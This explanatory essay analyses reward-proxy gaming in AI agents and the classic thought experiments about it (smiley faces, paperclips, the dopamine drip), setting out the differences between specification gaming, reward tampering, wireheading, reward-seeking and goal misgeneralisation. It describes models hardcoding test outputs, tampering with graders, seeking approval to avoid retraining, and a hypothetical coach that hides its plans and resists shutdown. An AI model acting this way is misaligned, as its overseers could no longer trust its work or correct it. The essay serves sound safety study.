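# Reward-proxy gaming by maximising agents, and which agent designs it requires

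## Agents, rewards and proxies, and four ways agent designs differ

Reward-proxy gaming is behaviour in which an artificial agent scores well on a measurable stand-in for a goal while failing at the goal itself. The classic worry is about a *maximiser*, an agent that takes whichever available option it expects to score highest and has no point at which it stops. Such an agent might find the scoring item that takes the least effort to produce and make it in vast quantity. Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, argued over versions of this idea in the 2000s. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore objected in 2014 that only a peculiar kind of design would behave this way. In 2022 Alex Turner, whose doctorate was on reinforcement learning, argued that training a system on reward does not generally produce a system that aims at reward. Much of the disagreement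 depends on what people mean by an agent, a goal and maximising.

### A robot that earns points for smiles

Suppose the designers of a household robot want it to make a family happy. Happiness is hard to measure, so they give the robot a camera and a program that detects smiles, and they award it one point for every smile the program reports.

The robot is an *agent*: it takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Researchers have not agreed on a much more precise definition. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that their field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. The robot's *policy* is the mapping from situations to actions that it follows, which might include "When someone comes through the door, say hello". The *reward function* is the rule that turns what happens into a number, here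 one point per detected smile.

The *true objective* is what the designers want the robot to bring about, a happy family. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that they optimise in its place, the count of detected smiles. The *recogniser* is the rule, classifier or learned model that decides whether something scores and how much, here the smile-detecting program. The robot can score points without making the family happy, because people may smile out of politeness and the program may count a photograph of a smile as a real one. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) treat this kind of mismatch as normal. Since nobody can write a reward function that perfectly captures a complex real-world task, they think it is often better to regard the reward function as a proxy than as the definition of the task.

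The robot cannot be sure what its actions will lead to, so it has to weigh possible results by their probability. An *expected value* is that weighted average. With some invented numbers, and assuming that a failed attempt earns nothing:

| Action | Chance that it works | Detected smiles if it works | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the kitchen | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Tell a joke at dinner | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
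| Hold a poster of a crowd up to the camera | 0.8 | 30 | 24 |

A maximiser holds up the poster. The arithmetic is right and the recogniser does what its programmers built it to do, so nothing has malfunctioned.

Decision theorists usually describe goals with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how good or how preferred it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

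EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o),

where the sum runs over every outcome o, P is the probability of that outcome if the agent performs A, and U is its utility. The basic rule of expected utility theory is to choose the act with the highest total. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If a successful joke were worth 1.5 rather than 4, it would still rank above a tidy kitchen as an outcome, but the kitchen would now win as an act, by 0.9 to 0.75. So a designer can rank every outcome correctly and still get the wrong behaviour.

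Reward and utility are both numbers that something might maximise, but a reward is a signal that arrives while the agent operates or trains, whereas a utility belongs to an outcome, whether or not any signal reflects it. The *reward hypothesis*, a common assumption in reinforcement learning, holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some number the agent receives. Abel and colleagues want a more careful version. They cite a 2023 proof by Michael Bowling and colleagues that a reward function of the standard kind can capture a set of preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires preferring one of any two outcomes or ranking them equally. If a family cannot compare a clean kitchen with a bedtime story, no such function fits its preferences.

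### How reward shapes a policy

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates it with a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off and earns one point only when the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm raises the probability of choices that led to more reward. Without being told the rule, the thermostat gradually learns to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

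Such training is meant to raise the *expected return*, the average total reward that a policy would collect. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor such as 0.9 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a smile ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as a smile now.

The smile-counting robot could learn in the same way. It tries things, the camera counts smiles, and the actions that preceded the smiles become more likely in similar situations. The algorithm responds only to the score, so if the robot happens to wave a poster at the camera during training, the algorithm will strengthen poster-waving as readily as joke-telling, and more strongly if poster-waving scores higher.

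Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to predict text and then to follow instructions, so reinforcement learning begins with a capable policy rather than a random one. For these models, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response. The reward comes from a *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's output in training or testing. Developers widely use two kinds of grader.

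One kind is a learned model of human preferences. People look at pairs of responses and say which they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the usual version, if the reward model gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂),

so a lead of two points means a predicted preference of about 88%. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose recipe led to ChatGPT, Lambert gives the scale as about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Developers usually also subtract a penalty that grows as the language model's outputs drift away from those of the model they started with. The penalty is there because the reward model is a proxy,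 and Lambert thinks its scores correlate with real usefulness at best.

The other kind of grader is an automatic check, for tasks where a program can test the answer. A language model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 earns 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 if not. If it is asked to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, it earns 1 if the code passes a set of tests, such as returning 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the key advantage of this method is that there is no flawed reward model to exploit. The only failure the method still allows is an incorrect answer that passes the check.

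That exception is large, because a function that contains only the three expected outputs, 0, 1 and 55, passes all three Fibonacci tests. The check is more reliable than a reward model's score, but it is still a recogniser, and passing it is still a proxy for working code. Even code that passes without gaming the tests may lack much of what the user wanted. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that checkable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. Lambert, however, regards models as fairly robust to this problem on such tasks, and reports that many developers dropped the drift penalty when they scaled up training on them.

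Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski and colleagues give the example of exams, which measure what students know until the pressure to pass is strong enough that some cheat. *Reward hacking* is the general term for scoring well on a proxy in ways that work against the true objective.

### Three senses of "maximising"

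People say that an agent "maximises" its reward, and they can mean at least three things by it.

The most literal is search. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use *optimizer* only for a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A smile-counting robot of this kind would draw up plans, predict the number of detected smiles for each, and carry out the plan with the highest number. Chess programs work similarly, examining many moves before playing one.

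A system may instead be the product of an earlier search for high scores, carried out during training. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle well because a human designer looked for a shape that would, though the cap itself does no searching. Likewise, a trained robot might have only habits, such as pulling a face whenever a child looks at it. Training kept those habits because they led to high scores, and the robot need not count or predict smiles.

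In the weakest sense of maximising, an agent behaves *as if* it were maximising. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* describes representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, she evaluates acts as if she were aiming to maximise expected utility, for some assignment of probabilities and utilities. An observer can thus fit a utility function to her choices without knowing how she makes them, and the fit alone reveals very little about the mechanism. Hubinger and colleagues remark that even a bottle cap has an objective in this sense, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

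These senses are easy to confuse. "Developers trained this robot on smiles, so it will look for ways to get smiles" starts with a fact about training and ends with a claim about search, which does not follow without a further premise. A trained network may itself carry out a search, but the objective it searches with need not be the one its developers trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to the doors or, just as competently, to the red objects. Both policies would have earned the same reward in training.

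A system can also hit a difficult target without search. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) objects to defining optimizers by search alone, because that excludes systems that steer. A heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to correct its course along the single path it actually flies, probably by formula. A plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment with no apparent target represented inside it. Demski is unsure exactly where the line between selecting and steering falls, but observes that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as in chess programs.

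### What "architecture" means: four questions

In machine learning, "architecture" often means the layout of a neural network. In arguments over whether reward-proxy gaming depends on an agent's architecture, the word has a broader meaning, and four questions cover most of it. The answer to one does not generally determine the answers to the others. For example, a network with no written goal might still run a search, and a robot with a very explicit goal might still settle for a modest score.

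1. Does the agent's score depend on incoming signals or on the modelled world? One version of the robot scores a plan by the number that the smile detector will report. Another keeps a model of the household and scores a plan by how many people in that model end up smiling, whatever the camera reports. The two versions can disagree about the poster.

2. Does the agent hold its goal as an explicit statement, or does the goal lie spread through a network? A programmer could write "maximise smiles" into the robot as a line of code that other parts of the program consult. A trained network may contain no such line, only millions of numerical weights that jointly produce smile-getting behaviour. Ordinary thermostats do store their target temperature, though Demski notes that one could build a thermostat-like device in which no single part represents the target.

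3. Does the agent choose actions by search at run time, or does it follow a policy that past reward has shaped? Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, describes a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. He expects the presses to strengthen routines for spotting and grabbing trash. A planner that worked out which actions lead to button presses would be a different machine, even if the two behaved identically throughout training.

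4. Does the agent take the top-scoring option, or does it stop short? The robot might look for the plan with the most smiles, or accept the first plan that promises ten. There are also degrees in between. In one rule that Karwowski and colleagues study, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(score/α), where α is a number that the designers set. Take two actions with expected scores of 3 and 2. With α at 10, the agent picks the better one 52% of the time, with α at 1 it does so 73% of the time, and with α at 0.1 almost always. Designers can also stop short during training, by ending it early or by penalising drift from the starting model. Both limit the *optimisation pressure*, which is how far a search or a training run has moved behaviour towards high proxy scores.

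## The thought experiments: smiling faces, paperclips and the dopamine drip

The worry about maximisers became famous through short stories about imaginary machines, which rarely explained how the machines worked. In an early example from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a sceptic imagines asking an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and the AI kills everyone by turning the whole Solar System into computing material. Yudkowsky was not very impressed, because he thought that such scenarios mostly came from imagining machines as people, and that this one alarms us only because we can all see that the behaviour is unfriendly. He also thought that designers might not have to compromise on an AI's design if they could build it to understand fully how people make that judgement. Within two years he used a similar story to criticise someone else's proposal.

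### Tiny smiling faces

Hibbard (2001) made the proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*. He wanted an alternative to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes in them. He suggested giving machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for humans. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as fixed values, so that human happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and would value what they predicted.

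Hibbard did warn against reducing a machine's values to one number, such as average human happiness, because the machine might cause the deaths of unhappy people. If three people score 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, and it rises to 8.5 when the third one dies. He preferred a machine that values people the way a mother values each of her children. But his warning was about how a machine should add up happiness, whereas Yudkowsky objected to how it would recognise happiness.

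Hibbard's email *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) quotes an early form of the objection from a message by Yudkowsky. SIAI was the institute where Yudkowsky worked, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky had written that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the kind of machine Hibbard proposed. The machine would seem to work until it had the physical means to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard replied that a machine that capable would know better.

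The version people remember is in Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Yudkowsky presents it as a technical failure, in which code runs exactly as written but does not do what the programmers think it does. He introduces it with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then classifies another 50 of each correctly. The Pentagon later finds that it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warns that the story may be apocryphal, but he regards failures of this type as a major practical concern.

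Suppose engineers train a network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. It might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligent machine that valued whatever the network classed as smiling would tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Nobody would notice anything wrong during development, because the machine could get smiles only by doing things its makers liked. Once it could build its own molecular machinery, it could make the tiny pictures far more easily than it could make people smile, and by then it would be too capable for anyone to modify without its consent.

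Yudkowsky repeated the argument in a blog post, *Magical Categories* (2008), and again in a 2011 paper. The 2011 version, which Loosemore (2014) quotes at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, adds two points. First, even a million training examples might not help, because if none of them is a molecular smiley face, the simplest boundary around the positive examples may well include such faces. Second, even a perfect recogniser of smiles would not be enough, because the machine would then fill the galaxy with as many real smiling human faces as the available matter could yield. Better training data might therefore narrow the gap in Hibbard's scheme between what the network accepts and actual smiles, but it would not close the gap between smiles and happiness, however accurate the network became about faces.

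By then Hibbard had changed the scheme. According to a footnote in Yudkowsky's chapter, a 2004 version has two layers: people's expressions of agreement train the machine to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognises then reinforces its actions. That would let people correct the machine about strange new cases. But the machine would also have to recognise agreement, and it might find easy ways to get that too. Yudkowsky raises this difficulty for a machine whose goal is its programmers' satisfaction with its code, which might rewrite the programmers' brains to achieve it.

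### Paperclips and squiggles

The earliest known public mention of a paperclip maximiser is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians, a futurist mailing list, on 11 March 2003. He refers in passing to an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips, without explaining how it came to have that goal. He remembers an earlier and fuller message, and in 2023 offered $200 to anyone who could find it, apparently without success.

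The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the idea twice in an academic paper the same year, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first says that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. Later he describes well-meaning programmers who design the goal system badly by mistake, so that the machine turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. The paper went online within days of a conference that began in late July 2003. Bostrom must have written it some time before that, so we can't tell from the dates who thought of paperclips first.

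In February 2004, Keith Henson, another member of the SL4 mailing list, suggested that a machine which thought about what paperclips are for might switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers, and end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004) replied in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" In Yudkowsky's design, learning makes the machine better at making paperclips but never changes its goal, so it could learn everything about stationery without adopting the goal of holding papers together.

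LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki page Yudkowsky helped write, defines the agent's utility as proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by how many seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. One paperclip that lasts a thousand years is therefore worth as much as a thousand that last one year each, and a convincing photograph of a paperclip is worth nothing. The agent would also refuse to change its goal, because it would expect the change to result in fewer paperclips.

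LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* describes two ways people have understood the story. In the first, the designers specified the wrong goal by telling the machine to make paperclips, and it did. Researchers call this an *outer alignment* failure. In the second, the designers specified some other goal, but the machine's internal processes ended up with one that nobody had chosen and looks arbitrary to a human. This is an *inner alignment* failure, and the maze-runner that learns to chase red objects instead of doors is a mild example.

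Yudkowsky says he meant the second reading. In a 2018 tweet, he described a superintelligence whose utility function seems "randomly-rolled" to us and happens to assign the most utility per gram to tiny molecular structures shaped like paperclips. The newer name suits this reading better because nobody would order a machine to make molecular squiggles.

The surviving messages do not show that he meant this from the start. In the 2004 exchange he advises anyone who wants something besides paperclips not to build a paperclip optimiser, which sounds as if somebody chose the goal. The edit history of Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* shows that the wiki's editors first credited the idea to Bostrom, then to conversations between him and Yudkowsky, and then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. They also replaced a plain statement of the original lesson with a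 report of what Yudkowsky has since said it was. The missing message might confirm his account, but the other reading remains common. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), an explainer for the data industry, treats Bostrom's story as a sequel to cases in which systems exploited the gap between a metric and what it was supposed to measure.

One test of whether a machine has gamed a proxy is how the designers' own recogniser would score the final result. A galaxy of molecular smiley faces would get an enormous score although nobody in it is happy, which makes it a clear case of gaming. But suppose that designers train a machine on smiles and it ends up pursuing squiggles instead. Their smile recogniser would give a galaxy of squiggles a score of zero. The machine has not gamed the proxy, because by this point it is not trying to score on it. So on the reading that Yudkowsky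 calls the original one, the paperclip maximiser is not a case of proxy gaming.

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is a less clear case of proxy gaming. The machine fully achieves the goal its programmers gave it by making real paperclips, without exploiting any recogniser's errors. If the programmers wanted paperclips only as a means to something else, such as a profitable factory, then the paperclip count was a proxy, and the machine maximised it at the expense of their real aim. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on their having such an aim. LessWrong's squiggle page also distinguishes the two cases, listing paperclips among morally neutral goals and smiles among proxies for human welfare.

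### Jars, a drip and a literal-minded genie

In other stories the machine aims directly at happiness or pleasure rather than at smiles. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine an unstoppable genie who will return in fifty years to collect a set of moral principles and then enforce them throughout the universe for ever. They call it a *Golem Genie*, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some tales does exactly as it is told, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper. The genie is powerful enough to use methods that no human would expect, and it recognises only precise rules, with no common sense to soften them. The story is meant to show that human values are hard to specify, since philosophers have yet to produce a moral theory that we would want such a genie to enforce.

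If somebody tells the genie to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant possible experience. A similar machine told to minimise human suffering would probably find a painless way to kill everyone. The outcome also depends on how the programmers define pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm cite research suggesting that certain brain regions add a "pleasure gloss" to sensations that are not pleasant in themselves. If the programmers define pleasure as this gloss, the machine might alter people's brains so that they get the most gloss from lying motionless on the ground. If they define it as anything that works like a reward signal, the machine can leave humans out and build trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal at the maximum.

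Muehlhauser and Helm think that a machine designed to satisfy people's desires would probably rewire people too, even though that goal sounds safer. People's preferences are inconsistent, so no possible world could satisfy them all, and different people's desires conflict. A machine could remove both problems by making everybody want only to lie on the ground.

Muehlhauser tells almost the same story in a FAQ for MIRI, which Loosemore quotes. A superintelligence with the goal of maximising human happiness might find it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest "sitting quietly in jars" than to run a utopia for people as they are. The psychologist Gary Marcus brought the idea to a wider audience in a 2012 *New Yorker* article, "Moral Machines". In his version, an all-powerful computer maximises human pleasure by putting everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Marcus compares such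 machines to a genie who grants what we asked for instead of what we really want. Loosemore calls this kind of machine the Maverick Nanny.

These cases differ from the smiley faces, because the people in the jars may really be happy. If they are, a happiness recogniser that accepts them is correct about their state of mind, but it takes no account of how they came to be in that state or whether they agreed to it. The dopamine drip is a stranger case, because it might not produce much pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm associate dopamine with desire and reward, and attribute pleasure to other parts of the brain. If they are right, a machine would choose the drip only if its programmers had defined pleasure as dopamine.

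### What the machines have to be like

Each story works only for certain answers to the four design questions, and its author usually leaves some of those answers unstated.

| Story | Proxy | What the recogniser accepts | Design choice left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley faces | Happiness as read from faces, voices and body language | Anything the trained network classes as a smile | The score depends on the modelled world, not on camera signals |
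| Paperclips, wrong goal | The paperclip count, if the designers had a further aim | Real paperclips | No number of paperclips is enough |
| Paperclips, unchosen goal | None | Nothing relevant, since the designers' recogniser has no say in the final goal | The trained system searches for ways to achieve a definite goal |
| Jars | Human happiness | A happy human brain, whatever made it happy | The machine takes the top-scoring plan, not the first good one |
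| Dopamine drip | Human pleasure | Brains full of dopamine | As with the jars |
| Golem Genie | Whatever moral theory somebody supplies | Whatever fits the letter of the theory | The genie finds its methods by search |

The unstated choice matters most for the smiley faces. A machine that scored plans by its camera signals could hold up a poster, like the household robot, and would gain nothing from smiles in distant parts of the galaxy. Yudkowsky's tiling scenario requires a machine that applies its recogniser to everything in its model of the world, including faces that no camera will see. Hibbard's proposal reads more like a reward signal that trains a learner. Muehlhauser and Helm are more careful, explaining in a footnote that they mean a future machine with a utility function over states of affairs, not today's reinforcement learners, which might seize control of their own reward.

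All the stories also require a machine that searches for plans. A robot with only the habits that got smiles in training would go on telling jokes and would have no reason to start designing molecules. Hibbard's machine already predicts the future, so it is a small further assumption that it makes plans. The unchosen-goal version of the paperclip story requires a larger assumption, that training produces both the search and a definite goal for it, since the designers wrote neither.

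## Specification gaming, reward tampering, wireheading and reward-seeking told apart

A household robot rewarded for each smile it counts could raise the count by holding a poster of smiling faces in front of its camera, or by editing the program that counts the smiles. Researchers often call both reward hacking. A robot might easily discover the poster trick by accident, but to edit the program it would need access to the computer and probably some understanding of it. So which designs are prone to reward hacking depends partly on which kind people mean.

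### Methods of getting reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses "reward hacking" for any easy solution that formally maximises an objective but perverts the designer's intent. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it might close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it might make more messes. If its designers notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach, and reward it for using bleach, it might pour the bleach down the drain. The term also covers an agent that tampers with the sensor that counts its score in a board game. Such tampering is possible because a physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions may be able to reach that device.

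Turner has since complained that the term conflates two behaviours. One, which he calls specification gaming, is finding unintended ways to produce output that scores highly. The other, reward optimisation, is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. But reward optimisation is a motive, and overwriting the reward function is only one method an agent with that motive might use, so it is clearer to name the methods and the motive separately.

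*Specification gaming* is reward hacking in which an agent is rewarded for an unintended solution even though the scoring process is working correctly. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it, and the scoring process correctly measured the bottom face as higher.

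*Reward tampering* is reward hacking by altering the process that computes or delivers the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, so each diamond in the goal area should earn 1 point and each rock should lose 1. With one of each, the reward is 1 − 1 = 0. But the two point values sit on tiles that the agent can walk over, and stepping on the rock tile changes its value from −1 to +1. The same rock and diamond then earn 1 + 1 = 2. An agent could also tamper with the human feedback that trains a reward function, or with the function's inputs. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived.

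*Wireheading* is when an agent takes control of its own reward signal so that the signal no longer depends on the task. Everitt and colleagues compare it to 1950s experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centre, and kept pressing it even when they needed food and sleep. The agent on the grid has tampered with its reward but has not wireheaded, because it cannot write the reward directly and still has to push objects into the goal area.

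Writers use these terms differently. Many call any tampering with a reward function wireheading. Krakovna and colleagues treat reward tampering as one of the problems within specification gaming, while Everitt and colleagues say that tampering excludes gaming, though several people worked on both pieces.

### Reward-seeking as a motive

*Reward-seeking* is choosing actions because of beliefs about what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) treat it as a matter of degree that can vary with the situation. A model might think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats. It might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or pursue approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding retraining.

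Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. In the racing game CoastRunners, an agent hacked its reward by driving a boat in circles, hitting targets for points, instead of finishing the race. Højmark and colleagues do not count this as reward-seeking, because the agent had no notion of a grader. If a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a competent reward-seeker does exactly that without hacking anything, and its behaviour alone will not distinguish it from a model that shares the developers' aims.

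### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that leaves out both method and motive. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

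J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If the first function is the proxy and the second is the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair, the functions are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans some combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy return rises from 0 to 1 while the true return falls from 2 to 1, so this proxy is hackable. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no change of rooms raises one return and lowers the other.

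A small change in what the owner values can make a proxy hackable. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each clean room, but the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2. The proxy is still unhackable. If the owner values a clean kitchen at 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth only 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen.

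So far the robot has always picked its rooms with certainty, but a *stochastic* policy may choose at random, with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward or one of the two gives every policy the same value. But in any finite set of policies where at least two behave differently, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and does not give them all the same value.

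Take three of the robot's policies, with the proxy that pays for the attic and bedroom:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 |

The proxy assigns no value to a clean kitchen, but it never ranks two policies in the wrong order, so it is unhackable on this set. A fourth policy could clean the attic and bedroom with probability 0.25 and otherwise clean nothing. Its proxy and true returns are both 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Switching from the kitchen policy to this one raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.5 but halves the true return. Any probability between 0 and 0.5 would also reverse the order.

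The size of the policy set matters because a finite set may leave out the policies that the proxy would rank wrongly. Stochastic policies fill these gaps. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so for any given reward function, the return rises fastest in the same direction from every policy. If policies are points on a map, and the proxy return rises fastest to the north and the true return to the north-east, then a short step west-north-west raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. A set of three scattered points may not contain two separated by such a step, but any set that covers an area does. This is still true if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because those sets also cover an area.

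Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts tiny losses, as well as reversals that training would almost certainly never find. For example, a dishwashing proxy is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot learning to wash dishes would almost certainly never find that policy. The theorem is about reward functions rather than agents, so it applies however the agent is designed. But the agent's design affects which policies it can reach and how strongly it optimises the proxy. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting either the policies the agent can reach or how strongly it optimises, unless designers stop optimising reward functions altogether.

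### Planning, and changing the reward process

The formal definition and the distinction between gaming and tampering both leave open whether the agent plans. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a post that models mathematically when training favours reasoning about reward, suggests asking separately whether the agent plans ahead and whether it treats the reward process as fixed or as a part of the world that it can change.

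The example is an AI fitness coach whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The scenarios are deliberately extreme:

| | Reward process is part of the world | Reward process is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans ahead** | The coach hides its plans, then sets its own reward to infinity, wipes out humanity and builds a fortress around its processors. | The coach hides its plans, then forces the user to do endless cardio on pain of death, with drugs for stamina, and stops anyone from switching it off. |
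| **Does not plan ahead** | The coach happens to tamper with its reward a little. Training strengthens the habit until it reliably sets the reward very high and stops anyone from changing it. | The coach happens to game its health measurements a little. Training strengthens the habit until it reliably threatens the user into exercising. |

The left column is wireheading and the right column is specification gaming. Either can in principle develop without planning, so showing that an agent does not plan is not enough to rule out tampering. But while a planner can choose something it has never tried, a coach that does not plan has to find by chance a mild version of the behaviour that is already rewarded, and its trainers have to let the habit grow.

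The post draws a different distinction, between a model that thinks about the grading process and optimises for that and one that just takes actions that lead to high reward. Even a coach that suggests sensible exercise could be a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker might attack the grader, or it might leave the grader alone and learn what it scores highly, so reward-seeking has no cell of its own in the table.

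### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a trained agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal there. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still skilfully reached the end but generally ignored the coin, apparently because it had learned to move right.

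This differs from reward hacking because the scoring process works correctly, giving zero to an agent that misses the coin. For goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues require that the agent's reward in the new environment is low and that its behaviour there fits the pursuit of some goal better than it fits a policy with no goal. Such behaviour is maximising in the "as if" sense, so it does not show that the agent searches for ways to reach the right-hand side.

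Sometimes an agent learns to treat a useful step towards the right goal as a goal in itself. In another of their games, an agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

The remedies differ too. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then handle coins anywhere in the level. More varied starting positions would not have fixed the Lego arm's behaviour, because flipping the block would still have earned reward. Reward-seeking may also be hard to remove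 by varying the training environments. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of the intended goal, and approval accompanies reward in every training environment.

### Five hard cases

Some real and imagined behaviours are difficult to classify even with these definitions.

If a model writes a Fibonacci function containing only the outputs that the unit tests check, this is specification gaming, because the model has altered nothing and the tests run as they should. It is unclear whether this has anything to do with reward. Steven Byrnes, in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, objects to calling it reward hacking when OpenAI's o3 model cheats in ordinary use, because there is no reinforcement learning reward to hack there. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) uses *task gaming* for cheating on a task set in a prompt, and *misspecified-reward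 exploitation* for unwanted behaviour that a flawed training reward has reinforced. The two often occur together, but a model can learn to game tasks even from training with perfectly accurate labels, so a hardcoded answer doesn't prove that the training reward was flawed.

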